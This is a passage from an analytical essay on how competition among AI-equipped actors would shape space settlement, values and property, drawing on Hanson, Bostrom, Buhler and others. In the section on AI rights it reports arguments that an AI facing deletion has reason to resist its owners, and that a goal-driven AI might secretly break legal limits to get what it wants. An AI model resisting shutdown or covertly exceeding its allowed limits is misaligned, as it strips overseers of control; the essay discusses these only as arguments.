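The same issue came up in 2026 in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Dai argued that settling space resembles the overuse of a common pasture, because settlers can claim more by burning more resources. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a tiny fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. Greenblatt had not studied the question closely and said the argument might be completely wrong.

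According to an AI-written answer that Dai posted, the energy needed rises without limit near the speed of light, so racers would have to convert almost everything into propulsion. The energy does rise this way, but the conclusion doesn't follow because, as Greenblatt's side replied, past some point adding another nine to 0.999 of light speed gives no meaningful advantage. Dai accepted this but suggested that racers could still gain by sending more colony ships, or warships to escort them.

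Dai illustrated this with two players who each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of their combined spending. If player A spends a and player B spends b, A ends up with:

> (0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

Each actor's best choice, given the other's, is to spend 0.25, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each. If neither had spent more than a token amount, they would have almost 1 each, so the contest wastes a quarter of the total resources.

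That result depends on the size of the prize. If the players were competing for 100 galaxies instead of one, each would spend everything it had, but together they would lose only one galaxy of the 101. They would waste the largest share, a third of everything, when the prize is two galaxies, twice what they own between them. They could face such a contest repeatedly as they spread. The model also assumes that extra ships always win a larger share. Sandberg describes something like this among racers who have reached the speed limit, where each extra probe is like a lottery ticket. But if the first ship to land can keep later ones out, extra ships help a player only until one of its ships is almost certain to arrive first.

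Another participant in the exchange used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy, but after studying the question put the chance at about 30 per cent. That estimate seems reasonable. The argument that settlers would burn almost everything to gain speed is weak, though the possibility that they would burn a lot to send more ships is mostly unexplored.

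### Many short hops or a few long ones

Hanson assumes that settlers will never build a seed that can quickly and reliably travel a million light years in one voyage. Seeds fail more often the further they go, so the fastest way to cover a great distance is to stop often. Sandberg starts from his earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, which found that a small part of one solar system's resources could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would build more probes on arrival and send them to the surrounding stars, so settling another galaxy would take only two hops.

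This difference accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose that in each generation, a settler gets slightly fewer surviving seeds than its rival because it spends something on other things. The table shows how many colonies it would have at the front for every 100 of its rival's:

| Number of hops | 10% fewer seeds | 1% fewer seeds | One in a billion fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 98 | almost 100 |
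| 60 | 0.2 | 55 | almost 100 |
| 300 | practically none | 5 | almost 100 |
| 10,000 | practically none | practically none | almost 100 |

Crossing our galaxy in hops of 10 light years would take about 10,000 hops. Over that distance, even a 1 per cent handicap would leave a settler with almost nothing compared with its rival. Over two hops, though, a settler could spend a tenth of its resources on comforts and still get most of what its rival did. A settler that postpones everything except expansion, as the 2012 reply recommends, has a handicap closer to the one in the last column and keeps up over any number of hops.

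Long hops would help the Reviewer more than the Reinvestor. If the Reviewer's colonies debated for a year before each launch, they would fall two years behind over two hops and 10,000 years behind over 10,000 hops. In Hanson's model, review at every stop is therefore a disadvantage, and the Reviewer could avoid it only by settling the rules before the first launch.

Even excellent probes might need to make some stops on intergalactic voyages, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light and never accelerated again could reach about 4 billion light years. Stopping every billion years to speed up again would extend this to 7.5 billion, and stopping more often would add very little. Ord calculates that ships travelling at a steady speed could reach 90 per cent of the galaxies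 within their range in 60 billion years. A ship that stopped every billion years would make about 60 stops in that time.

In the 2026 exchange, Dai suggested that settlers might not compete effectively beyond perhaps ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. That distance is typically millions of light years, so reaching the furthest galaxies could take hundreds of hops. If settlers could also turn stars into usable energy quickly, colonies in the middle of the expansion would always have new targets to burn resources for. Selection would then have much more time to act than in Sandberg's account, though still far less than in a race of 10-light-year hops.

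*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a probe could gather material and copy itself in flight, then arrive as a swarm. Suppose an ordinary probe heads for a galaxy 100,000 light years across, and one that copies itself in flight follows 10,000 years later. The ordinary probe arrives first but needs about 50,000 years to spread through the galaxy. The swarm reaches every part of the galaxy at almost the same time and takes most of it.

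According to the essay, this is likely to be disastrous. To use material in its path, a moving ship must bring some of it up to its own speed and throw the rest backwards, which makes the discarded material harder for anyone else to use. The first and fastest swarm would gain the most, so a large part of the reachable universe might end up as rocket exhaust.

A commenter replied that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little gain. The faster ship needs about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens a million-year journey by about 9,000 years, or 0.9 per cent. It would lose that entire gain if it made its route 1 per cent longer to pass more stars. The essay's author answered that ships could refuel rarely enough to keep their average speed above 90 per cent of light speed, so they would compete mainly to make fewer stops. But making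 fewer stops means longer hops, which leave fewer generations for selection to act on.

### When a late launch wins

Sandberg also considered a race between two groups from the same civilisation. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins by sending probes of the same size to the same places and using its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one would see this and do the same. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, so it has reason to hide its plans or choose its targets at random.

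The richer group can still lose by rushing. In one of Sandberg's examples, Group 1 has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and launches straight for a destination 200 light years away, travelling at 83 per cent of light speed and arriving after 240 years. Group 2 can manage only 55 per cent of light speed, so a direct flight would take 361 years. Instead, it claims nearby stars first and uses their resources for a much faster launch. It arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of Group 1.

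Group 2 has to gather resources for between 7 and 40 years. If it takes less time, it won't be fast enough, and if it takes more, Group 1's lead will be too large. Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier estimated that putting captured resources to use could take about 40 years. That delay would probably spoil the plan over a distance of 200 light years but make almost no difference over two million. Group 1 has also made a serious mistake, since it could have claimed the same nearby stars first.

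A later ship can also win because its technology is better. If a delay of d years raises a ship's speed from v₁ to v₂, the later ship arrives first when:

> L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

L is the distance in light years, and the speeds are fractions of the speed of light. Near light speed, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light years. Over 200 light years, the same delay requires an increase of about one part in 200. Taking time to prepare is therefore far more useful in long races than in short ones.

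Sandberg infers that rich groups may wait to launch until technology stops improving. Poorer groups would lose a race in which everyone had mature technology, so they might launch early and in secret. Obedient AI would make it easier to keep the launch secret.

### What waiting costs the Reviewer

If nobody else is racing, waiting costs almost nothing. Ord calculates that the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. In absolute terms this is about three whole galaxies a year, but as a share of what is available it is tiny:

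| Years of delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.98% |
| 10 million | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 98% |
| 1 billion | 80% |
| 10 billion | 20% |

The shares are similar for any ship faster than about 2 per cent of light speed. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what the settlers do, by more than one part in 5 billion. An assembly should debate for 1,000 years if that would make its decision even slightly better. Waiting for faster ships would also be worthwhile, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of speed. Ships travelling at 10 per cent of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume that ships travelling at nearly light speed could.

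None of this holds if a rival leaves first. If the Reviewer waits one year and the Pure Expansionist has equally fast ships, the Pure Expansionist can reach every target a year earlier. If it also has enough ships to claim them all, the Reviewer's loss grows from one part in 5 billion to everything.

Faster ships could in theory help the Reviewer. If it launched ten years late, ships travelling near light speed and 0.01% faster than its rival's would overtake them about 100,000 light years away. The Reviewer would lose our galaxy but could win nearly all the others. However, the Pure Expansionist has equally capable AI, so it could build the same ships and launch them at the same time.

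The rival would also have more resources by then. At the resource density in Sandberg's example, a rival that spread out at 55 per cent of light speed for ten years would have reached nearly three solar systems' worth of material. If the Reviewer still had only a quarter of one solar system, the rival could devote about ten times as many resources to the race for distant galaxies, once it had put that material to use. The nearest stars are a negligible share of the universe, but the rival could use their material to build ships to claim the rest.

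The contest might end even sooner. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors around the sun, will probably gain a decisive advantage, unless someone has already gained one through AI. The commenter expects this in perhaps 10 to 35 years. If so, the Reviewer should worry most about delays in building industry within the solar system, long before any ship leaves for another galaxy.

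Hanson's racers grow at home first anyway. In two versions of the model, Hanson shows that settlers shouldn't launch until their local economy has started to slow, because resources that are still multiplying quickly will produce more seeds later. The Reviewer could use that period to debate settling space, as long as its AI kept its economy growing as fast as its rivals'.

The best time to agree on rules would also be while the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, because richer and better-equipped expeditions can then overtake anyone who leaves early. Hanson expects this ability to fade as growth slows. After enough independent settlers have left at high speed, nobody behind them can reward or punish them effectively.

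If the Reviewer can't get an agreement, it could still launch before deciding what its resources are for. Its probes could claim star systems, preserve them and wait for orders. Radio or laser messages travel faster than the probes, so the assembly could send its decision later. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed takes about 10 million years longer than light to cover a billion light years. The assembly could debate for 10 million years and its orders could still arrive before the probe, provided that the probe could detect them and verify that they were genuine. For a star 1,000 light years away, the assembly would have only about ten years.

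This would let the Reviewer postpone most of its choices, but not the choice to claim the systems. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the allocation or settlement of resources in space among the things that could become locked in after advanced AI arrives. A probe can receive new instructions after it leaves, but nobody can catch it if it is travelling close to the speed of light. The assembly would therefore have to decide in advance who could give the probes orders, what they should do if they met a rival, and whether they could harm anyone already living at their destination.

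## How competition changes what the winners value

The Reviewer's plan to claim star systems now and decide how to use them later works only if the assembly still wants to use them well when it votes. A population of principals can come to care more and more about expansion, even if most started out wanting something else. The comparisons so far have mostly treated each principal's values as fixed.

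### How expansion becomes the goal

The most direct way is for those who already like expanding to get richer. Suppose four equally rich principals reinvest 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of their income because they enjoy growing, and each one's wealth grows at that fraction of 10 per cent a year. The average fraction reinvested, weighted by wealth, starts at 50 per cent. It follows from the replicator equation that this average rises at the rate:

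> dz̄/dt = r × Var(z)

Here z is the fraction a principal reinvests, z̄ is the weighted average of z, and Var(z) is the variance of z across principals. The growth rate of a principal that reinvests everything is r. With a variance of 0.05, the average rises by half a percentage point a year at first. It reaches 70 per cent after 50 years and 77 per cent after a century, even though no principal has changed the fraction it reinvests. It can never pass 80 per cent, because unequal growth only spreads values that some principal already holds.

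Bostrom considers people who value happy and varied lives but sometimes turn into single-minded competitors, or have children who do. Their way of life can last only if at least as many people change the other way. Suppose both groups' wealth grows equally fast, but each year 1 per cent of the first group's wealth passes to converts and heirs who care only about expansion, and none comes back. The first group would keep 37 per cent of its original share of total wealth after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. If 0.1 per cent of the expansionists' wealth flowed back each year, the first group's share of the total would settle at about 9 per cent.

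Cautious owners could easily convert to expansionist values much more often than the reverse. A movement devoted to growth has visible successes, and frightened people often prefer a simple, urgent creed to a call for further thought. Obedient AI would not prevent these conversions, because it would serve whatever goals its owner came to hold.

Means can also turn into ends. The Reinvestor's founders want their endowment to serve a purpose, but if it pays out nothing for a century, people can judge the trustees only by its growth during that time. A trustee who remembers the purpose and one who thinks growth is the purpose will make nearly all the same decisions, so they are hard to tell apart. They will disagree when a profitable investment would damage the eventual purpose. The trustee who cares only about growth will make that investment, get the better record, and may well choose the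 next trustee. When the payout is due, the board may see no reason to make it.

Assadi suggests that goals could disappear once they no longer help anyone compete, much as whales lost their feet. This could be hard to reverse by choice, because if people later get a chance to stop competing and decide what the future should be like, they will decide based on values that competition has already changed.

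A foundation run by people has to recruit from the general population, so its values tend to drift towards those of its recruits. AI trustees bound to the founders' instructions could protect the Reinvestor from this drift.

### The price of faithful successors

An actor that doesn't mind what its successors want has a further advantage because it doesn't have to spend resources choosing and checking them. Several countries have founded colonies that later broke away and became very influential. A parent country that wanted loyalty might never have founded such a colony if it had foreseen the break, while one that only wanted to spread its language would count the colony as a success.

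Suppose a principal has enough resources in each generation to produce two successors as powerful as itself. Without checks, one successor in ten wants something different from the principal. Spending 5 per cent of the resources on checks reduces this to one in a hundred, and spending 20 per cent reduces it to one in a thousand.

| Resources spent on checks | Successors per generation | Faithful successors per generation |
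|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.60 |

A principal that wants faithful successors benefits from some care, but not from perfectionism. A principal that is happy with any successors will not check whether they are faithful. After 20 generations, it would have about 3.4 times as many successors that satisfy it as a principal that wanted faithful ones and spent 5 per cent on checks. But its lineage would stop growing if its members no longer wanted successors at all.

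The advantage depends almost entirely on the share of resources that checking uses. If perfect checks used only 0.01 per cent of resources, the gap after 20 generations would be 0.2 per cent.

### Will values and competition come apart?

This disadvantage matters to a wider dispute about whether competition will keep shaping values once advanced AI exists. The simplest argument that it will is that some values help their holders compete. People who love hard work, for example, tend to outdo people who love leisure.

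The familiar reply is that people who love leisure can compete now and rest later. If everyone did this, competition would no longer favour any particular values, and the future would depend on who held the most resources at the start.

Postponing one's goals in order to compete is pointless unless one's later self and successors still share them, and this is harder to ensure for some values than for others. An actor with subtle ideals has to verify far more about its successors than one that wants power for whoever succeeds it. Competition would therefore still favour actors with less demanding values, even if everyone were perfectly far-sighted.

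Selection among far-sighted actors can favour zealots over well-meaning people, because zealots can be patient too. Some optimists expect such selection to reward only patience. They argue that the most influential people in a thousand years will be the successors of those who care most today about what happens then, and that people who care about the distant future tend to mean well. But suppose patient, well-meaning people start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and patient zealots with 0.2 per cent. The well-meaning group's wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the majority's, and the zealots' grows 8 points faster. The well-meaning group's share peaks at 20 per cent after about 84 years, when the zealots have half of the world's wealth. After 150 years the zealots have more than 94 per cent.

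Nobody knows whether zealots would grow faster. They may recruit quickly in a crisis and use methods that others reject, but they also tend to refuse compromises and make enemies. The example only shows that patience alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

Successors are hardest to check when they are of a new kind. Where there are unclaimed resources and untried technologies, an actor can gain a lot by experimenting with new kinds of successors, but it cannot easily predict what they will want. Once everything has an owner and technology has stopped changing, an actor gains less from carelessness. Human history offers a little evidence that strictness is a disadvantage, since the most powerful societies today are not the ones that control their members' opinions most tightly. But human societies could not easily read minds or copy them exactly, so the evidence may not apply to AI.

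If every AI reliably served its owner, most of the sacrifices needed to preserve the owner's values would become unnecessary, because a new AI would pursue its owner's goals however unfamiliar its design. Heirs, colonists and uploads would still have goals of their own. An owner that expanded only through AI could therefore preserve its values more easily than one that wanted a growing population of citizens. The Reviewer's assembly could send probes across the galaxy at little risk to its values, but founding self-governing cities there would be much riskier.

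### Would our descendants value only descendants?

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they value having more descendants. Evolution favours creatures that do whatever leaves them the most descendants in the long run. When they have brains, selection gives them habits that would make sense if the creatures had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans have a jumble of desires that they poorly understand, but they can also think abstractly, and an abstract goal is more useful than a jumble of habits in a varied and changing world.

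Hanson thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under almost any form of government. If a world democracy or an autocrat decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at influencing that decision. Spreading only part of one's way of life is also not enough. Someone who makes purple more popular has not won the evolutionary contest if the rest of what they stand for is shrinking, because the fashion for purple will eventually fade too.

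According to Hanson, the only way to avoid this is to stop or drastically slow evolution. That would take a strong government over all of civilisation, would work only until civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk a slow decay. Hanson does not think it is worth these drawbacks. He adds that there may be many stable outcomes, including some in which having as many descendants as possible also serves other values, but that overlap could be hard to maintain.

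The argument is more convincing about behaviour than about values. While competition lasts, a Reinvestor that wants descendants only as a means will act like one that wants them for their own sake, so selection does not favour one over the other. They will act differently only once competition eases. The prediction holds only if competition continues for a very long time and successors keep differing from their predecessors in ways that they pass on.

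Error correction could keep a probe's instructions intact, and it would also prevent such differences if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file. But today's AI systems have no such file, and an AI's goals may change as it learns.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a way round this. A society could store the original AI built to enforce its constitution and reload it from time to time to check that later AIs had not changed their goals as they learned. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to give final rulings on the American constitution.

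Bostrom had suggested something similar for individuals in 2004. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer, which could reverse the change within a certain period if it judged the result to be worse. But the overseer might not understand a mind that had become much more capable, and rivals would not have to wait for it to decide. Bostrom also doubted that anyone could prevent every dangerous change in values. New abilities, combinations of mental modules and ordinary growing up could all have effects that nobody predicted, and a society that banned all of them would stagnate.

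If all four principals froze their values today, no new expansionists would appear, but the Pure Expansionist would keep its values and could still outgrow the rest. Competition stops shaping values only if values are stable and actors with different values can compete equally well.

Selection also requires actors to differ, and rival principals may differ less than their rivalry suggests. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson observes that many countries have adopted similar policies without a world government, because the elites who set policy now share a single culture. If this continued, most principals might treat expansion similarly. But even a small group outside that culture could grow large if it expanded faster and nobody stopped it.

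### Would concern for suffering survive?

Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, argues that concern for suffering is particularly likely, among good values, to lose out. Buhler compares two groups that both value happiness, one that wants to prevent suffering and one that does not mind it at all. Expanding into space could cause suffering through wars, through the creation of minds that suffer as they work, or by giving cruel people new powers. The group that wants to prevent suffering will slow down to take precautions that the other group skips.

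Buhler calls the handicap a *disvalue penalty*, which is how much bad an actor would cause, by its own standards, for each unit of good if it produced as much good as possible. Suppose an actor could produce 10 units of good and 2 of suffering, for a net value of 8. If it used a tenth of its resources for precautions, it could cut the suffering per unit of good by three-quarters. It would then produce 9 units of good and 0.45 of suffering, for a net value of 8.55, so it should take the precautions. A rival that didn't mind suffering would skip them and produce 10 units of good, one more than the careful actor.

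If the same thing happened at every hop of an expansion, the careful actor would lose little over two hops but almost everything over sixty. Buhler argues that it could not postpone all its precautions against suffering until after the expansion. An actor has to work out how to avoid a war before it meets a potential enemy, and any suffering among the minds that carry out the expansion would happen during it. Those who care about suffering also have more to lose if their successors' values go wrong, so they have reason to put more effort into checking them. If they joined their rivals' project to argue for caution from within, they would slow it down, and the others would have reason to push them out.

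The argument's premises are plausible, but its importance depends on how often precautions set the careful actor back. If it could design an AI workforce once that worked well without suffering, it would be set back once and then keep up. It would keep falling further behind only if every new stage required new precautions that set it back again. Buhler claims only that concern for suffering is a disadvantage when other things are equal, and is deeply uncertain how much the effect matters.

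### What the winners' world would contain

Bostrom describes two forms the world might take if selection continued until the winners cared about hardly anything except expansion. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads have outsourced so many of their mental functions that no whole minds are left. Modules that follow a common standard spread because they work together most easily, and perhaps none of them is conscious. In that case, the society might be far richer and more intricate than ours with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom compares its systems to corporations and states, which are complex but, most people assume, feel nothing beyond what their members feel.

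Bostrom objects to the loss of consciousness, not to machines replacing biological humans. He allows that mental modules may have to be tailored so closely to one another that bundles resembling human minds would remain the most efficient. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only for human brains.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but their lives are bleak. Humans enjoy games, art, friendship and jokes because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In the future, the best competitors might do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

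Play and art might survive as ways of showing off, but Bostrom is sceptical. A peacock's tail is useful to its owner because only a healthy bird can support one, and a future mind might write poetry for the same reason. However, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copyable minds would not need. There may also be less wasteful ways to prove one's worth, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Nor does display need to have any value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

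Obedient AI weakens both scenarios a little, because conscious owners could enjoy the proceeds of work done by mindless machines. The Delegator could hand over every business decision and still spend its time on things it enjoys. The scenarios threaten owners only if owners who enjoy their wealth lose most of it to owners who don't, or if owners gradually replace parts of themselves to keep up.

It is also unclear how much would disappear in a world of pure expansionists. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other, so intelligence would probably survive. Something mindless could spread where nothing resisted it, much as a virus can kill a person, but it would do badly against intelligent opponents. Expansionists would be conscious too if every mind that models itself and the world around it is conscious, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to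 say whether that is true. Pleasure seems less secure, although creatures that want things might feel something when they get them. Beauty is even more doubtful. Some fast things are beautiful, such as gazelles, but few people find missiles beautiful, so competition for speed wouldn't guarantee beauty.

Cooperation has better prospects, though it may not extend to outsiders. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that selection among copied minds would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Members would be extremely cooperative with each other, but the advantage of working with close copies gives them no reason to be kind to strangers, especially those too weak to give anything in return.

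The expansionists might also be more varied than the word suggests. If no single strategy beats all the others, their world could resemble an ecosystem, with many ways of life continually adapting to one another. Whether that would be good depends partly on how one feels about nature today, which contains a great deal of both beauty and pain.

Some people would welcome such a world, a few because they value strength and growth for their own sake, and others because they think power and goodness will eventually coincide. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, for example, saw evolution as a movement towards God in which complexity, consciousness and love increase together. Hanson does not promise that outcome. He calls his prediction one of the most disturbing he knows, but he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be strange.

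Assadi deliberately leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. His definition requires that almost nobody would have chosen such a future, but it doesn't require that the future be bad. He notes that evolution produced much of today's world, which contains many good things. But fitness and goodness are different properties, and he thinks it would be strange to assume they are perfectly correlated.

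A strong but imperfect correlation between competitiveness and goodness could still leave most of the possible value unrealised. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of life, and both traits follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. The most competitive way of life would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in competitiveness but only 1.6 above average in goodness, while the best would be about 3.2 above average in goodness. If each standard deviation of goodness makes a way of life ten times as valuable, the winner would be about 40 times as valuable as an ordinary one and about a fortieth as valuable as the best. Intense selection could also weaken the correlation, since the most extreme competitors may succeed by means unrelated to what made ordinary competitors good.

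Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* takes a similar view of the stakes. It describes an earlier argument that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value, but adds that a narrow target is not always hard to hit. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, yet flight evolved more than once. But flight evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so the example is a reason for optimism about selection only if the best ways of life are also good at spreading. If they are not, people would have to aim for them deliberately. The definition of existential risk that Assadi uses includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so an unchosen future could be an existential catastrophe even if most of those living in it were glad to be alive.

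## What property rights protect a slower actor from

Falling behind would harm the Reviewer much less if its rivals could not take what it already owned. Suppose courts and police enforce property law perfectly, even against the strong. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* addresses the separate question of whether a powerful majority would keep upholding the law.

Say the Reviewer owns a power station that produces 10 units of energy a year. Its factories turn each unit of energy into 2 units of goods, or 20 a year. The Reinvestor's better factories get 5 units of goods from each unit of energy. If resources went to whoever could produce the most with them, the Reinvestor would get the power station. Secure title lets the Reviewer refuse to sell it, for any reason and for as long as its assembly likes.

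The Reviewer can also sell the energy. At a price of 3 units of goods per unit of energy, it gets 30 units of goods a year instead of 20, and the Reinvestor makes a profit of 20. If the Reinvestor and other buyers later learn to get 20 units of goods from each unit of energy and bid the price up to 15, the Reviewer receives 150 units a year without having invented or built anything. The Reviewer's share of the world's output will still fall if world output grows faster than the Reviewer's income.

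*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses "peaceful human disempowerment" to mean a future in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and influence without major violence. A slower actor could lose wealth and influence relative to faster ones in the same way.

### Law or shared values?

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* argues that people who worry about powerful newcomers should care more about sharing a legal order with them than about whether they have the right values. It asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for people they already knew and liked, good and cheap products, demand for their skills and little crime, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about demand for their skills but would still need the neighbours to respect their property.

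Humans among far more capable robots would be like retirees, with savings but little useful work to offer. If the robots dealt with humans under the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" would buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a strange, rich world. The Reviewer would be in a better position than these retirees because its AI is as capable as anyone's.

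Hanson allows some exceptions to his advice not to care much what others want. Neighbours' tastes matter if they crowd the same hiking trails, and their politics matter if they can vote to overturn the law. The crowding exception is serious for the Reviewer. A neighbour who wanted to write poetry would need little land or energy, but the Pure Expansionist wants as much as it can get of these and other resources that everyone else needs. Hanson's advice is least convincing when the neighbour is a Pure Expansionist.

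### Trade as a reason for peace

Property and contract rights might also make powerful newcomers less likely to attack. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes this case for AIs that have goals of their own. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property and the owner can delete it, so the AI has reason to resist and humans have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights corporations have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

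In Salib and Goldstein's model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 units and ends all dealings, while an ordinary trade is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, peace has yielded more than an attack would have. The model doesn't discount later trades, and Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only raise the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000 units. That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 3 per cent a year with one trade a week, or about 22 per cent with one a day. A rival therefore has the most reason to keep the peace if it is patient and trades often.

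Each side must also expect the other to be peaceful. In the model, if future trade is worth 6,000 units to each side, attacking is the better choice when the chance that the other side is about to attack is above 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold is 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. We can infer little from this about how people treat a partner who has nothing left to sell.

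Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that legal freedoms would give AIs less reason to deceive people. Suppose an AI of roughly human ability wants only to make paperclips. Stealing them would risk getting it shut down, but if it could own property, it could buy or make them openly. A critic in the comments replied that wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that would gain by crossing them will look for a way to do so secretly. The critic thinks commerce among humans depends heavily on their desire to fit in, which AIs may lack.

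The argument changes a good deal when the newcomers are principals with obedient AI. Firms and states already have these rights, and giving them to an obedient AI would in effect just give its owner another bank account. The critic's objection loses some force because most owners want to fit in and their AI would respect that, but it still applies to an unscrupulous owner.

Other changes make peace less secure. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because any of these could upset the balance of power. An expansionist firm would have similar freedoms from the start, since it can already buy better AI, run as many copies as it can afford and keep its plans secret.

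The slower side must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres, as long as this saves the AIs a scarcer resource such as computer chips. They accept that the argument fails if energy is the scarce resource, since humans need it too. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says the main difference between their proposal and his is that theirs relies on AIs still wanting to employ humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that the main protection is that seizing one group's property would undermine everyone's trust in ownership.

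The Reviewer's AI workers would be no better than its rivals', so it would gain little from hiring them out. It would gain more by trading its land and energy. If it sold these outright, its rivals would soon have no further reason to deal with it, but if it rented them out, the trade could continue indefinitely.

### Outbid without being robbed

Someone who owns nothing scarce can lose badly even if everyone obeys the law. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes how land was the main constraint on production for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor. AI could reverse this by making labour easy to produce. Like Epoch AI, Korinek (2021) expects land and energy to be the main constraints in the long run, and their owners to receive the gains from higher productivity.

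Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model machines that can replace human workers perfectly. At first, each extra machine lowers total wages and raises the total return on capital by the same amount. If people can produce more of every kind of capital, wages may recover as capital accumulates. But if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land, real wages fall and landowners receive all the gains.

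Suppose a valley has 1,000 plots of land and 1,000 workers, 900 of which are machines. Half of the valley's output goes to workers and half to landowners, and output grows with the square root of the number of workers. At first, a worker earns 10 units of goods a year and a plot rents for 10. Ada owns one plot and doesn't work. Ben works and owns nothing. Each needs half a plot for food and shelter, which leaves them 5 units a year each.

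| Workers in the valley | Yearly wage | Yearly rent of a plot | Ada has left | Ben has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 too little |
| 16,000 | 2.5 | 40 | 20 | 17.5 too little |

Once there are more than 2,000 workers, Ben can't afford his half plot. With 16,000, the valley produces four times as much as it did at the start and Ada is four times as well off, but Ben could rent only a sixteenth of a plot with his wage. Nobody has stolen from him or broken a contract, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't help him.

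Ben still has a job. By comparative advantage, he can always do something useful, because the machines' time is worth more in other work. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out that this doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food and living space. Owning a machine wouldn't have protected him the way owning a plot protected Ada, because the machines' wages fall with his. The Reviewer would face the same danger if most of its holdings were AI workers.

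The example assumes land stays as important as ever. Korinek and Stiglitz mention that very capable AI might overcome one shortage after another, for example by collecting energy beyond the Earth. Rents might then stop rising, and whoever had paid a high price for land would lose money.

### Losses with no remedy in court

Harm that reaches people through prices is an ordinary result of competition, and property law mostly doesn't protect against it. You can sue a neighbour who burns down your workshop, but usually not one who opens a better workshop and takes your customers. Likewise, a tenant can't sue the people who bid up his rent.

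Some physical harms also affect things that nobody owns. If a rival surrounded the sun with solar collectors and dimmed the light reaching the Earth, the Reviewer could sue only if the law had given somebody a right to that light. Compensation can't protect anyone from the risk of extinction, because no victims or courts would remain. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other. Only rules that apply beforehand, such as requiring a licence for dangerous technology, could protect the Reviewer from a reckless rival.

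Property law can even hold a slower actor back. Suppose the Reinvestor and the Reviewer start with equal wealth, and the Reinvestor patents a factory design that lets it grow 10 percentage points a year faster. If the law prevents copying for 20 years, the Reinvestor will end up about 7.4 times as rich as the Reviewer. Weak enforcement would help the Reviewer, because its AI could copy the design at once.

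Wealth can also buy the favourable laws that Bostrom warned about. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that where money dominates politics, increasingly rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution. They might do better as a group by sharing their gains and keeping the public on their side. But each innovator adds only a little to overall inequality, so each has reason to lobby for its own tax exemption. If such lobbying produced a cap on the price of the Reviewer's energy, even honest courts would enforce it.

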